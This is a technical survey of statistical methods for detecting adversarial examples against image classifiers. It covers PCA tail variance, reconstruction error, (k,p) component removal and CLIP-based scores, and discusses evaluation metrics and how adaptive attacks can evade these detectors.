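# Detecting adversarial examples one input at a time with PCA, Bayesian uncertainty and structural similarity

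## What a per-input detector does and how it is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take an image's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. The changes to an image are often too small for a person to see. An adversarial-example detector is a separate check that runs alongside the classifier and is meant to reject such inputs. A per-input statistical detector computes a single number from one image, compares it with the values that ordinary images give, and flags the image if the number is unusual.

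The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda, and the network GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007 on the network's numerical scale, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the images.

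That limit of 0.007 is the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated norm. Suppose a classifier $f$ correctly labels a benign input $x$, meaning one that nobody has altered to fool the model. An adversarial example is then an input $x'$ with $\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon$ and $f(x') \ne f(x)$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the norms in common use. The $L_0$ norm counts the changed pixels, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one value. The norm must be stated because the same change can have different sizes under different norms. For example, if each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image moves by 0.007, the change has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.007 but an $L_2$ size of about 2.7.

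Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes are enough to change a network's prediction. Suppose part of the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect on the sum grows with $n$, while the change to each pixel stays at ε. With 150,528 values, ε = 0.007 and $m$ = 0.01, the sum moves by more than 10. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. No single pixel looks odd, so a detector has to look for evidence in the pattern across thousands of pixels.

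### From one image to a decision

Detection is a more modest aim than robust classification, because a detector only has to reject the altered panda image, not label it a panda. In *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) place detection at the inference stage, when training is over and the defender controls only the incoming inputs. The detector takes one query and labels it "adversarial" or "benign".

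The procedure is much the same whatever the statistic:

1. The defender fits a statistic to a set of benign images, for instance their mean and spread in some coordinate system. This yields a function $s(x)$, the detection score, that anyone can compute from one image.
2. The defender computes the score for other benign images and picks a threshold $\tau$ that only a small share α of them exceed.
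3. When a new image arrives, the system computes $s(x)$. It rejects the image if $s(x) > \tau$ and otherwise accepts the classifier's answer.

With 5,000 benign images in the second step and α = 0.02, $\tau$ is the value that 100 of them exceed. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses the same 2% target to set thresholds on benign development data, in experiments on models that handle both images and text. For some statistics, a low value is the suspicious one. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) describes such a rule, which accepts an input when its metric is above the threshold. Flipping the statistic's sign makes the two conventions identical.

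These steps require no adversarial examples, which is much of their appeal. Other detectors learn from adversarial examples, usually by training a second network to tell them from benign images. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, objected that such a network learns only the attacks in its training set, and that nobody knows how much of the space of possible attacks this covers. But their own method also needs labelled adversarial examples, to fit the logistic regression that combines its two scores, so Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, list it among the supervised detectors.

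### Counting the errors

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only adversarial examples that fool the classifier, which is sensible because failed attacks don't need to be detected.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the true and false positive rates. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, note that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it never flags a benign image, or worthless if it flags many of them. They recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, but the proportion of alarms that are false does.

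Many papers give a single figure instead, the AUROC. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It has a simpler meaning too:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{adv}}) > s(x_{\text{benign}})\big),$$

the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random benign input, with ties counting as half. A score that carries no information gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

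The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide how a detector performs at the strict thresholds a working system would need. For example, a detector that scores half of all adversarial examples above every benign image and cannot distinguish the other half from benign images has an AUROC of 75%. At a 1% false positive rate, it catches just over half of the attacks. A second detector, whose benign and adversarial scores follow two bell curves of equal width, can have the same AUROC but catch less than 9% of the attacks at that false positive rate.

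### Single inputs, sets and query histories

Unlike a per-input detector, a set-level test checks whether a batch of images as a whole came from the benign distribution. Carlini and Wagner describe a version in which the defender knows that the images in the batch are either all adversarial or all natural, and only has to say which. *USAD* (2026) also computes its statistic between sets. A set-level test can combine evidence from many images, but its result on a mixed batch does not show which images to reject.

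Stateful detection records queries and looks for patterns across them. It targets black-box attackers, who can submit inputs and read the answers but cannot inspect the model. Such attackers may need tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026). Successive frames from a security camera are similar too, so their system looks for similar queries whose outputs are also correlated over time. It reached a true positive rate of 1.00 with a false positive rate of at most 0.06. However, a query record is of little use against someone who prepares the adversarial example on a private copy of the model and submits it once. A per-input detector keeps no record of earlier queries and judges each submission on its own.

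### The off-manifold hypothesis

The usual argument for why an adversarial example should have an unusual score starts from the idea that natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays, most of which look like static. Researchers picture natural images as lying on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Feinman and colleagues argued that moving along this surface changes what an image shows, so a perturbation that fools the network without changing what the image shows must push the image off the surface. They explicitly assumed that adversarial examples do not lie on the data manifold. The other per-input statistics rely on some form of this hypothesis, which needs to be tested.

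Even if that assumption holds, detection may be hard. Feinman and colleagues separated the case where an adversarial example ends up far from the images of the wrong class from cases where it ends up close to them. A distance or density measure should catch the far examples. For the close ones, they hoped to detect them from the model's uncertainty.

There is good evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) projected adversarial examples onto an approximation of it. The projection almost always landed on the original image, so the distance to the manifold was nearly the full size of the perturbation, and the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. Part of this effect is easy to see on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which certain background pixels never vary, so an attack that changes them leaves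 the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists other papers with similar findings, all on synthetic data or small datasets.

The evidence that adversarial examples need not leave the data manifold comes from attacks designed to stay on it. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used data whose manifold is known exactly. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point was on. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a search restricted to the sphere did find errors. On the inner sphere, these were an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. A detector that measured distance from the sphere would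 give all of these adversarial examples a score of zero.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, for any model with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 99% accuracy and 500 dimensions, the formula gives about 0.10. This result is for spheres, not photographs, and the same search found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions.

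For image data, the difficulty is that nobody can write the manifold down. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) stressed how hard it is to decide whether a given image lies on it, and noted the poor record of defences built on the hypothesis. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) approximated the manifold in two ways and reported that attacks confined to the approximated manifold succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) concluded that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples, since some lie on it.

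The weak form of the hypothesis is that attacks designed only to fool the classifier usually leave the region of natural data, and the evidence supports it fairly well. The strong form, that every adversarial example must lie outside that region, is false on the spheres and doubtful for images. A detector can rely on the weak form as long as attackers don't take the detector into account.

### The attacks and the datasets

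A few attacks recur throughout the experiments. All of them use the network's gradients, which measure how each small change to the input would alter the output.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small steps of the same kind and clips the result so that it stays within the budget.
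- Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes repeated steps within the budget, but starts from a random point near the image, often several times over.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels by a large amount, picking those that do most to push the answer towards a chosen wrong class.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, and has a setting for how confident the network should be in its mistake.

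FGSM was designed for speed and does not search for the best perturbation available, though it can still have a high success rate. Goodfellow and colleagues obtained a 99.9% error rate on one MNIST model with ε = 0.25. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, compared FGSM with BIM on 50,000 images. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest perturbation size, but BIM produced better adversarial images at most of the sizes that a viewer would see as slight noise or not notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at nearly the same level of error, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

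FGSM and JSMA are therefore weak tests, and passing only these is little evidence that a detector works. Carlini and Wagner report that a detection network that caught simple attacks with 99% probability caught only 81% of adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, while flagging 28% of benign images. Despite this old warning, some papers still rely on FGSM. Sharawy and colleagues (2026) tabulate the effects of FGSM alone, although *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) repeats that FGSM underestimates worst-case vulnerability. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) follows better practice. It reports AUROC for five attack families, including PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks), and also tests a detector fitted on PGD examples against the other four.

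The datasets differ at least as much as the attacks. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. MNIST is the easiest to work with, but results on it are the least trustworthy. Carlini and Wagner found that several detectors that did well on MNIST were useless on CIFAR-10.

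### What the attacker knows

A detector's test results can vary widely depending on what the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge, and they generally let the attacker inspect the classifier at every level. The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the parameters, and can search for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector is called an adaptive attack.

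The zero-knowledge test is the minimum, and a detector that fails it will fail the others. To simulate an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half. The defender trained a classifier on one half, with an extra output class for adversarial inputs, and the attacker trained a similar model on the other. Keeping the parameters secret gave the defender almost no protection. Adversarial examples made against the attacker's model fooled the defender's model 98% of the time, the same rate as with no defence, and the changes were only 4% larger.

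For the perfect-knowledge test, the researcher builds the detection score into the attack's objective. In *USAD*, for example, the attack searched for perturbations within the budget that raised the classifier's error while lowering the detection statistic. None of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017 withstood an attack of this general kind. *GraphRectify* (2026) also notes that detectors that seem reliable against non-adaptive attacks can fail against adaptive ones, and it uses detector-aware attacks for its final evaluation.

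A failed adaptive attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. The detector may be good, or the attack's search may have got stuck because the gradients it relied on were uninformative, a problem called gradient masking. *Learning to Verify* (2026) therefore recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the perturbations stay within the stated budget, and reporting both how often the attack succeeded and how often the detector caught it.

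## Principal components of the input image

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simple way to turn the off-manifold hypothesis into a detection score. It approximates the curved manifold with a flat one, defined by perpendicular directions in pixel space that are ranked by how much benign images vary along each. A small perturbation should stand out most in the directions where benign images hardly vary.

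### From the covariance matrix to two scores

The defender starts with $N$ benign images and writes each one as a list of $D$ pixel values, where $D$ is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If $\mu$ is the average image, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(x_n-\mu)(x_n-\mu)^\top.$$

Each entry of the covariance matrix measures how strongly two pixels vary together. The principal components are the eigenvectors $u_i$ of this matrix, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each component is a pattern of pixels, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the benign images along it. By convention, the components are ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The first ones mostly capture broad patterns of light and dark, and the last ones, called tail components, capture fine differences between nearby pixels.

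Two neighbouring pixels show why the low-variance components matter. Suppose each pixel has a variance of 0.05, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and their correlation is 0.98. The first component is then their shared brightness, with variance 0.099, and the second is the difference between them, with variance 0.001. An attacker who brightens both pixels by 0.03 moves the image 0.13 standard deviations along the first component, while one who brightens one pixel and darkens the other by 0.03 moves it 1.3 standard deviations along the second. Both changes have the same $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ size, but the second is ten times as large when measured in standard deviations.

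The coefficient of an image along component $i$ is $c_i = u_i^\top(x-\mu)$. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives the whitened coefficient $z_i = c_i/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, which has a variance of 1 across benign images.

The first detection score is the variance of an image's whitened tail coefficients, from some component $m$ to the last:

$$s_{\text{var}}(x) = \frac{1}{D-m+1}\sum_{i=m}^{D}(z_i-\bar z)^2,$$

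where $\bar z$ is their average. This variance runs over the coefficients of one image, not over a set of images, so the defender can compute it for every submission. For a typical benign image it should be near 1.

The second score is the reconstruction error. The defender rebuilds the image from its first $k$ components alone and measures the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version. If the columns of $U_k$ are the first $k$ eigenvectors,

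$$s_{\text{rec}}(x) = \big\lVert (x-\mu) - U_kU_k^\top(x-\mu)\big\rVert^2 = \sum_{i>k} c_i^2.$$

The second equality holds because the components are perpendicular, so whatever the first $k$ leave out is exactly the tail.

Both scores depend only on the tail coefficients but weight them differently. In the reconstruction error, a component with $\lambda = 0.01$ contributes on average 100 times as much as one with $\lambda = 0.0001$, so the components just after the cut-off tend to dominate. Whitening gives all of them equal weight. This makes the variance score more sensitive to the last components, but also dependent on accurate estimates of tiny eigenvalues. With too few images, the smallest eigenvalues are underestimated and even new benign images look unusual, so the threshold has to be set using images that were not used to fit the PCA.

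Neither score is specific to images. *Evaluating the Potential of Quantum Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) uses closely related scores to detect network intrusions: sums over the top and bottom components, and the squared reconstruction error.

### How a small perturbation shows up in the tail

Suppose an attacker moves every pixel by ε, some up and some down. The squared length of the perturbation is then $D\varepsilon^2$. If the perturbation spreads evenly over all $D$ components, each one receives $\varepsilon^2$. If it is also unrelated to the image, the variance along component $i$ rises from $\lambda_i$ to $\lambda_i + \varepsilon^2$, and the whitened variance rises from 1 to

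$$1 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

With ε = 8/255, a common budget on CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.00098. The whitened variance becomes about 1.01 along a component with $\lambda = 0.1$, a negligible change. It becomes 10.8 along a component with $\lambda = 0.0001$ and 985 along one with $\lambda = 0.000001$.

Eigenvalues this small occur in CIFAR-10 images, for which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* found eigenvalues below $10^{-6}$. The paper also computed an effective number of dimensions, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, which equals $D$ when all $D$ eigenvalues are the same and 1 when only one is nonzero. For images of a single CIFAR-10 class, it was about 10 out of a possible 3,072.

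Pooling many coefficients makes the score steadier. If 573 whitened coefficients were independent and followed a bell curve, their variance would typically stay within 0.06 of 1, and a rise to 1.2 would be easy to spot. The variance differs more between real images, because a photograph of gravel has much more fine detail than one of a clear sky.

The even spread is a simplification. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) considers the other extreme, in which the whole perturbation $\Delta x$ lies along component $i$. The variance there can then reach $\lambda_i + \lVert\Delta x\rVert^2$, so its ratio to the benign variance can reach $1 + \lVert\Delta x\rVert^2/\lambda_i$. In measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, FGSM perturbations came much closer to this upper limit along the last component than random noise did.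 So FGSM puts more than an even share into the tail, which helps the detector. However, the derivation assumes that the perturbation is independent of the image, and an attacker has no reason to make it so.

One explanation for why attacks favour the low-variance principal components is that classifiers rely on them. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing size varies a lot, but some insects have larger wings than the smallest birds, so the best classifier also has to use a feature that varies little, such as the presence of a beak. Training converges slowly along these low-variance directions, which leaves the decision boundary so close to the data there that a small perturbation is enough to cross it.

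*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) supports this explanation with an experiment that rescaled the principal components of MNIST images, giving more weight to high-variance components and less to low-variance ones. At one perturbation budget, the success rate of a fast-gradient attack fell from 41.42% to 17.06%, while accuracy on benign digits fell only from 97.47% to 97.32%. The attack had evidently depended on the low-variance components. But these components are unusual in MNIST, which matters a great deal for detection.

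### Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used the variance of the whitened tail coefficients as their only feature. (The same paper also has a detector based on a learned decoder.) They chose the tail separately for each dataset:

- On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, it ran from the 10,000th coefficient to the last.
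- On CIFAR-10 it started at the 2,500th coefficient, which leaves 573.
- On MNIST it started at the 700th, which leaves 85.

They attacked the classifiers with FGSM, using a step of 10/255, and with an iterative attack that took steps of 1/255. They kept an adversarial example only if the classifier gave more than 50% probability to a wrong class they had picked at random.

On FGSM examples, the AUROC was 100% on all three datasets. On iterative examples it was 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on MNIST. Every FGSM example had a tail variance more than ten standard deviations above the benign average. On MNIST, the gap was more than 10 billion standard deviations.

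Hendrycks and Gimpel then tried to evade their own detector. They repeated the iterative attack, this time requiring the tail variance to stay within one standard deviation of the benign average. The search produced no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They didn't run this test on Tiny-ImageNet, where they had used someone else's attack code.

The result is weaker than it looks because the requirement was stricter than the one a real attacker would face. If benign scores follow a bell curve, 32% of benign images would fail it too. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate would accept any score up to 2.3 standard deviations above the average. The search for adversarial images may also have been poor. In their study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way to write an attacker's objective often makes a defence look much more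 robust than it is. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that future attacks might bypass their detectors completely.

### The border of the MNIST images

A gap of 10 billion standard deviations is suspicious because it suggests that the standard deviation is close to zero. To find out why, Carlini and Wagner computed the average absolute size of each of the 784 coefficients on MNIST, for benign digits and for adversarial examples from their own attack. The averages were the same for the early components but very different for the late ones, as the 2016 paper had reported. The detector did catch attackers who were unaware of it.

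The difference came from the edges of the images. MNIST digits are centered in a larger grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last principal components consist mostly of these border pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. These 74 were among the 85 coefficients in Hendrycks and Gimpel's tail. Whitening divides each coefficient by its component's standard deviation. For a component with a variance of $10^{-30}$, the standard deviation is $10^{-15}$, so a change of 0.01 along it gives a whitened coefficient of ten trillion.

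In effect, the detector was checking whether the border was still black. A rule that rejects any digit with an unusual border pixel would probably do about as well without PCA. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that an attack could avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. They concluded that the signal was an artefact of MNIST and not an intrinsic property of adversarial examples.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) studies PCA as a step before classification. Its review of earlier work still repeats the original finding that adversarial inputs tend to have abnormally large variance along some principal directions.

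### The conflict over CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, whose images have no black border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between benign images and adversarial examples, and called the detector ineffective there. But Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported AUROCs of 100% and 92.8% on the same dataset, and border pixels cannot explain those figures.

The size of the perturbations might. If FGSM moves all 3,072 values by 10/255, the perturbation has an $L_2$ size of 2.17. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not give the size of their iterative examples in the PCA test, but in another CIFAR-10 experiment with the same step size it was 0.43. Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network needed an average of only 0.169. The even-spread formula turns these sizes into a predicted whitened variance along a component with $\lambda = 0.0001$:

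| Attack on CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ size | Predicted whitened variance | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step 10/255 | 2.17 | 16.4 | AUROC 100% |
| Iterative, step 1/255 | 0.43 | 1.6 | AUROC 92.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.169 | 1.09 | No detectable difference |

The predictions are in the same order as the results. The Carlini-Wagner perturbation is about 13 times shorter than the FGSM one, and since variance depends on the squared length, it can add about 165 times less variance to the tail. On this account, Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector worked on CIFAR-10 because their attacks changed the images far more than necessary.

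This account is plausible but unproven. Neither paper tested the detector against the other's attack on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner also compared the average size of each coefficient, not the variance of one image's tail. And by the formula, even their small perturbation should be visible along the very last components, since with $\lambda = 0.000001$ it would raise the whitened variance to about 10. Their attack may put less than an even share of the perturbation into those components, or the variance score might have detected something that their comparison missed. Running both attacks through the same detector, on the same network, would settle whether the account is correct.

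### Perturbations that leave the tail alone

A more serious problem remains even if the detector works well on ordinary attacks. Let $P = U_kU_k^\top$ be the projection onto the first $k$ components, and suppose the perturbation $\delta$ uses only those components, so that $P\delta = \delta$. The part of the altered image that the first $k$ components leave out is

$$(I-P)(x+\delta-\mu) = (I-P)(x-\mu) + (\delta - P\delta) = (I-P)(x-\mu).$$

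This is the same vector as before the attack, so the reconstruction error is unchanged, however large $\delta$ is. Each coefficient after the $k$-th is also unchanged, so the whitened variance of a tail starting after $k$ stays the same. No threshold on either score can distinguish the altered image from the original, because their scores are equal.

In practice the equality is only approximate because image files store pixel values as whole numbers. Rounding adds a variance of about $1.3\times10^{-6}$ along each component, which is negligible unless $\lambda_i$ is similar in size or smaller.

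Carlini and Wagner found that such perturbations can still fool a classifier and that Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector does not catch them. To measure how much harder this restriction makes an attack, they tested the main defence from *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, which trains the classifier on only the first $K$ components, so changes to the others have no effect. They trained 26 small, fully connected networks on MNIST, with $K$ between 9 and 784. The most robust network kept 25 components, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the one that kept all 784. Even so, it was less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard type for images.

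To remove the effect of the network type, they then projected each digit onto its first $K$ components, turned the result back into an image and trained a convolutional network on these images. The network was no more robust than an undefended one, so on MNIST an attacker who leaves the later components unchanged is still nearly as effective.

Reconstruction error has another weakness, unrelated to small perturbations. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) proves that any point built entirely from the retained components has zero reconstruction error, and that such points can lie arbitrarily far from all normal data. A meaningless picture made of the first $k$ components would therefore score as more normal than a benign photograph, whose fine detail gives it a positive error.

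Adding the leading components to the score doesn't help much, because benign images vary so widely along them. Even if a perturbation with an $L_2$ size of 0.169 lay entirely along a component with $\lambda = 0.1$, it would move the image by only about half a standard deviation. Cheng and colleagues fitted one detector to the first 32 components of CIFAR-10 images, and its average AUROC across eight attacks was 50.0%, no better than chance.

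### The least significant components as features

The same paper contains the most direct successor to the 2016 detector. Cheng and colleagues fitted a density model to the coefficients of the last 32 components in benign images, rather than combining the coefficients into a single variance. An image is suspicious if its coefficients have low density under this model. They added 13 features that measure the curvature of the classifier's loss around the image and at several of the classifier's layers. The detector needs no adversarial examples for training.

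The combined detector had an average AUROC over the eight attacks of 94.9% on CIFAR-10, 89.7% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 94.6% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On CIFAR-10, the tail features alone reached 88.5% and the curvature features alone 86.0%, so combining them improved detection. Increasing the number of tail components from 32 to 64 did not.

The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was at least 99.9% for FGSM, BIM and PGD with a budget of 8/255, all of which can change every pixel. It was 94.3% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, 84.6% for DeepFool, which looks for the shortest step across the decision boundary, and 82.5% for an attack that changes one pixel. The AUROC for AutoAttack was 98.9%, but its budget was 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, which makes it a poor test of the detector's sensitivity.

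Part of the tail signal does not depend on which network the attacker targeted. When Cheng and colleagues made the adversarial examples on a network other than the one they were defending, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell only to 91.4%, although it fell to 59.0% for DeepFool.

Harmless noise also adds variance to the tail, which is a problem for any score of this kind. The researchers fitted the detector to clean images, then added random noise to the benign test images and measured how well it separated them from adversarial examples. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 8/255, the AUROC fell from 94.9% to 86.7%, and at 32/255 it fell to 78.4%. They considered this fairly robust. With a camera that works in poor light, though, the detector would raise many more false alarms unless the defender also fitted it to noisy images.

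### Removing components until the answer changes

Researchers can also use PCA to probe the classifier. In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2020), Jere, Herbig and colleagues apply it to each image separately. They treat each of the 224 rows of an ImageNet picture as a data point with 672 values (224 columns times three colours). This gives up to 224 components without using any other image, and avoids a covariance matrix with more than 150,000 rows and columns.

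The detector starts from the full image and removes principal components one at a time, beginning with the least important. After each removal it rebuilds the image and runs the classifier again, stopping when the predicted class changes. The (k,p) point consists of the number of components needed for the prediction, $k$, and the probability of the predicted class at that stage, $p$. If an adversarial prediction depends on fine detail, it should change sooner than a benign one.

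Jere and colleagues tested three networks against three attacks (DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner), with 100 adversarial examples for each of the nine combinations and 128 benign images. They trained a second classifier to separate the benign and adversarial points, which makes the method supervised. This classifier was right 94.81% of the time when the training and test examples came from the same network and attack. When they came from different combinations, the average detection rate was 93.36%.

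Those three attacks all try to keep the total change or the number of changed pixels small. Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, repeated the experiment with a wider range, on 500 ImageNet pictures and the network ResNet-18. With a linear classifier on the (k,p) points, they got these test accuracies:

| Attack | Budget or setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
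| Carlini-Wagner | – | 99.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.01 and 0.1 | 83.5% and 84.5% |
| PGD | 0.01 and 0.05 | 79.5% and 58.5% |
| FGSM | 0.03, 0.1 and 0.5 | 69.5%, 64.0% and 81.0% |

They called the original results "highly optimistic". A small neural network in place of the linear classifier raised the lowest figure to 70.5%.

The Carlini-Wagner attack is the easiest to detect and FGSM is among the hardest, which is the reverse of the pattern for tail variance. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to the attack's design. Because the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the change to the image, it raises the wrong class's score just above the true one's and stops, so removing a few components is enough to restore the correct prediction. On ResNet-18, the first new prediction was the correct label for every Carlini-Wagner example. FGSM disturbs the scores of many classes at once, and its examples are not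 as close to the decision boundary.

The (k,p) point largely measures how near an image is to a decision boundary, so an attack can be strong against one statistic and weak against another. An attacker could also evade the detector by using a somewhat larger perturbation to make the model more confident in its mistake. Gupte and colleagues suspected that an attacker who knew of the defence could bypass it, but they did not test this.

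### Adding random noise to the tail

Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient detection of adversarial images*, use noise to test whether an image lies close to a decision boundary. Their method, PERT, computes principal components from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For each new image, it adds random noise to the last 1,000 coefficients, rebuilds the image and classifies it again. It does this up to 25 times and flags the image if the label changes once. Noise in these coefficients barely alters what the image shows, so a benign image should usually keep its label.

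PERT flagged 1.9% of benign images. At that false positive rate, it detected 75% of FGSM examples, 75% of PGD examples, 95% of examples from L-BFGS (an early attack that also searches for a small change) and 100% of Carlini-Wagner examples. The attacks rank in the same order as for the (k,p) point, as expected, since both methods search for nearby boundaries.

More trials help detect the attacks that are harder to catch. With five trials instead of 25, PERT caught only 50% of FGSM examples and 55% of PGD examples, with 1.2% false positives. Increasing the trials from five to 25 raised the false positive rate surprisingly little. If every benign image had the same chance of changing its label in each trial, the rate would have risen to nearly 6%. The false positives must therefore come mostly from a few benign images that already lie near a boundary, and using fewer trials would not prevent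 many of them.

Running the classifier 25 times per image takes a lot of computation, and a benign image normally needs all 25 runs. An adaptive version, APERT, also measures how far the predicted probabilities move and stops as soon as the evidence is clear either way. On a test set that was half adversarial, it needed about two runs per image on average, while PERT needed 13 to 16. With false positive rates between 4.5% and 5.9%, APERT detected 98% of Carlini-Wagner, 94% of L-BFGS, 88% of FGSM and 84% of PGD examples. These attacks, too, targeted only the classifier.

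### PCA without pixels

Two papers from 2026 apply PCA to features instead of raw pixels. *AD$^2$* (2026), on attacks against self-driving systems, includes a detector that passes a network's features through a nonlinear function before PCA, because plain PCA had failed on such features. The detector uses the reconstruction error as its score.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the first principal component rather than the last ones. CLIP is a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space, where an image lies close to a caption that fits it. The detector measures how close an image is to ten captions, such as "An image with high-frequency noise". The defender computes these ten similarities for 200 benign images, standardises them and runs PCA on them. A new image's detection score is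 its position along the first component.

The first component makes sense here because the ten numbers are already meant to measure tampering, so PCA only has to combine them into one. But the first component is the direction along which benign images vary most, and attacks don't necessarily move images along it. Krakover and colleagues chose it because it worked better than the minimum, maximum or mean of the similarities.

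They tested seven attacks on four classifiers, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks that need one. Among the methods they compared, their detector had the best average result on three classifiers and the second best on the fourth. The smallest perturbations were again the hardest to detect. A simpler detector, which used only an image's position in CLIP's space, reached an AUROC of 93.9% on FGSM but 66.3% on Carlini-Wagner and 66.8% on DeepFool.

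Moving from pixels to CLIP can reveal changes to the leading pixel components that pixel-space PCA misses, because those changes can still alter the similarities. But CLIP is a neural network, and attackers can manipulate it like any other. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* searched for images that CLIP would match strongly to a given caption. The matching images filled more than 135,000 of the 150,528 dimensions of pixel space, even when the caption was a string of random letters.

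## Distance and density in the network's hidden layers

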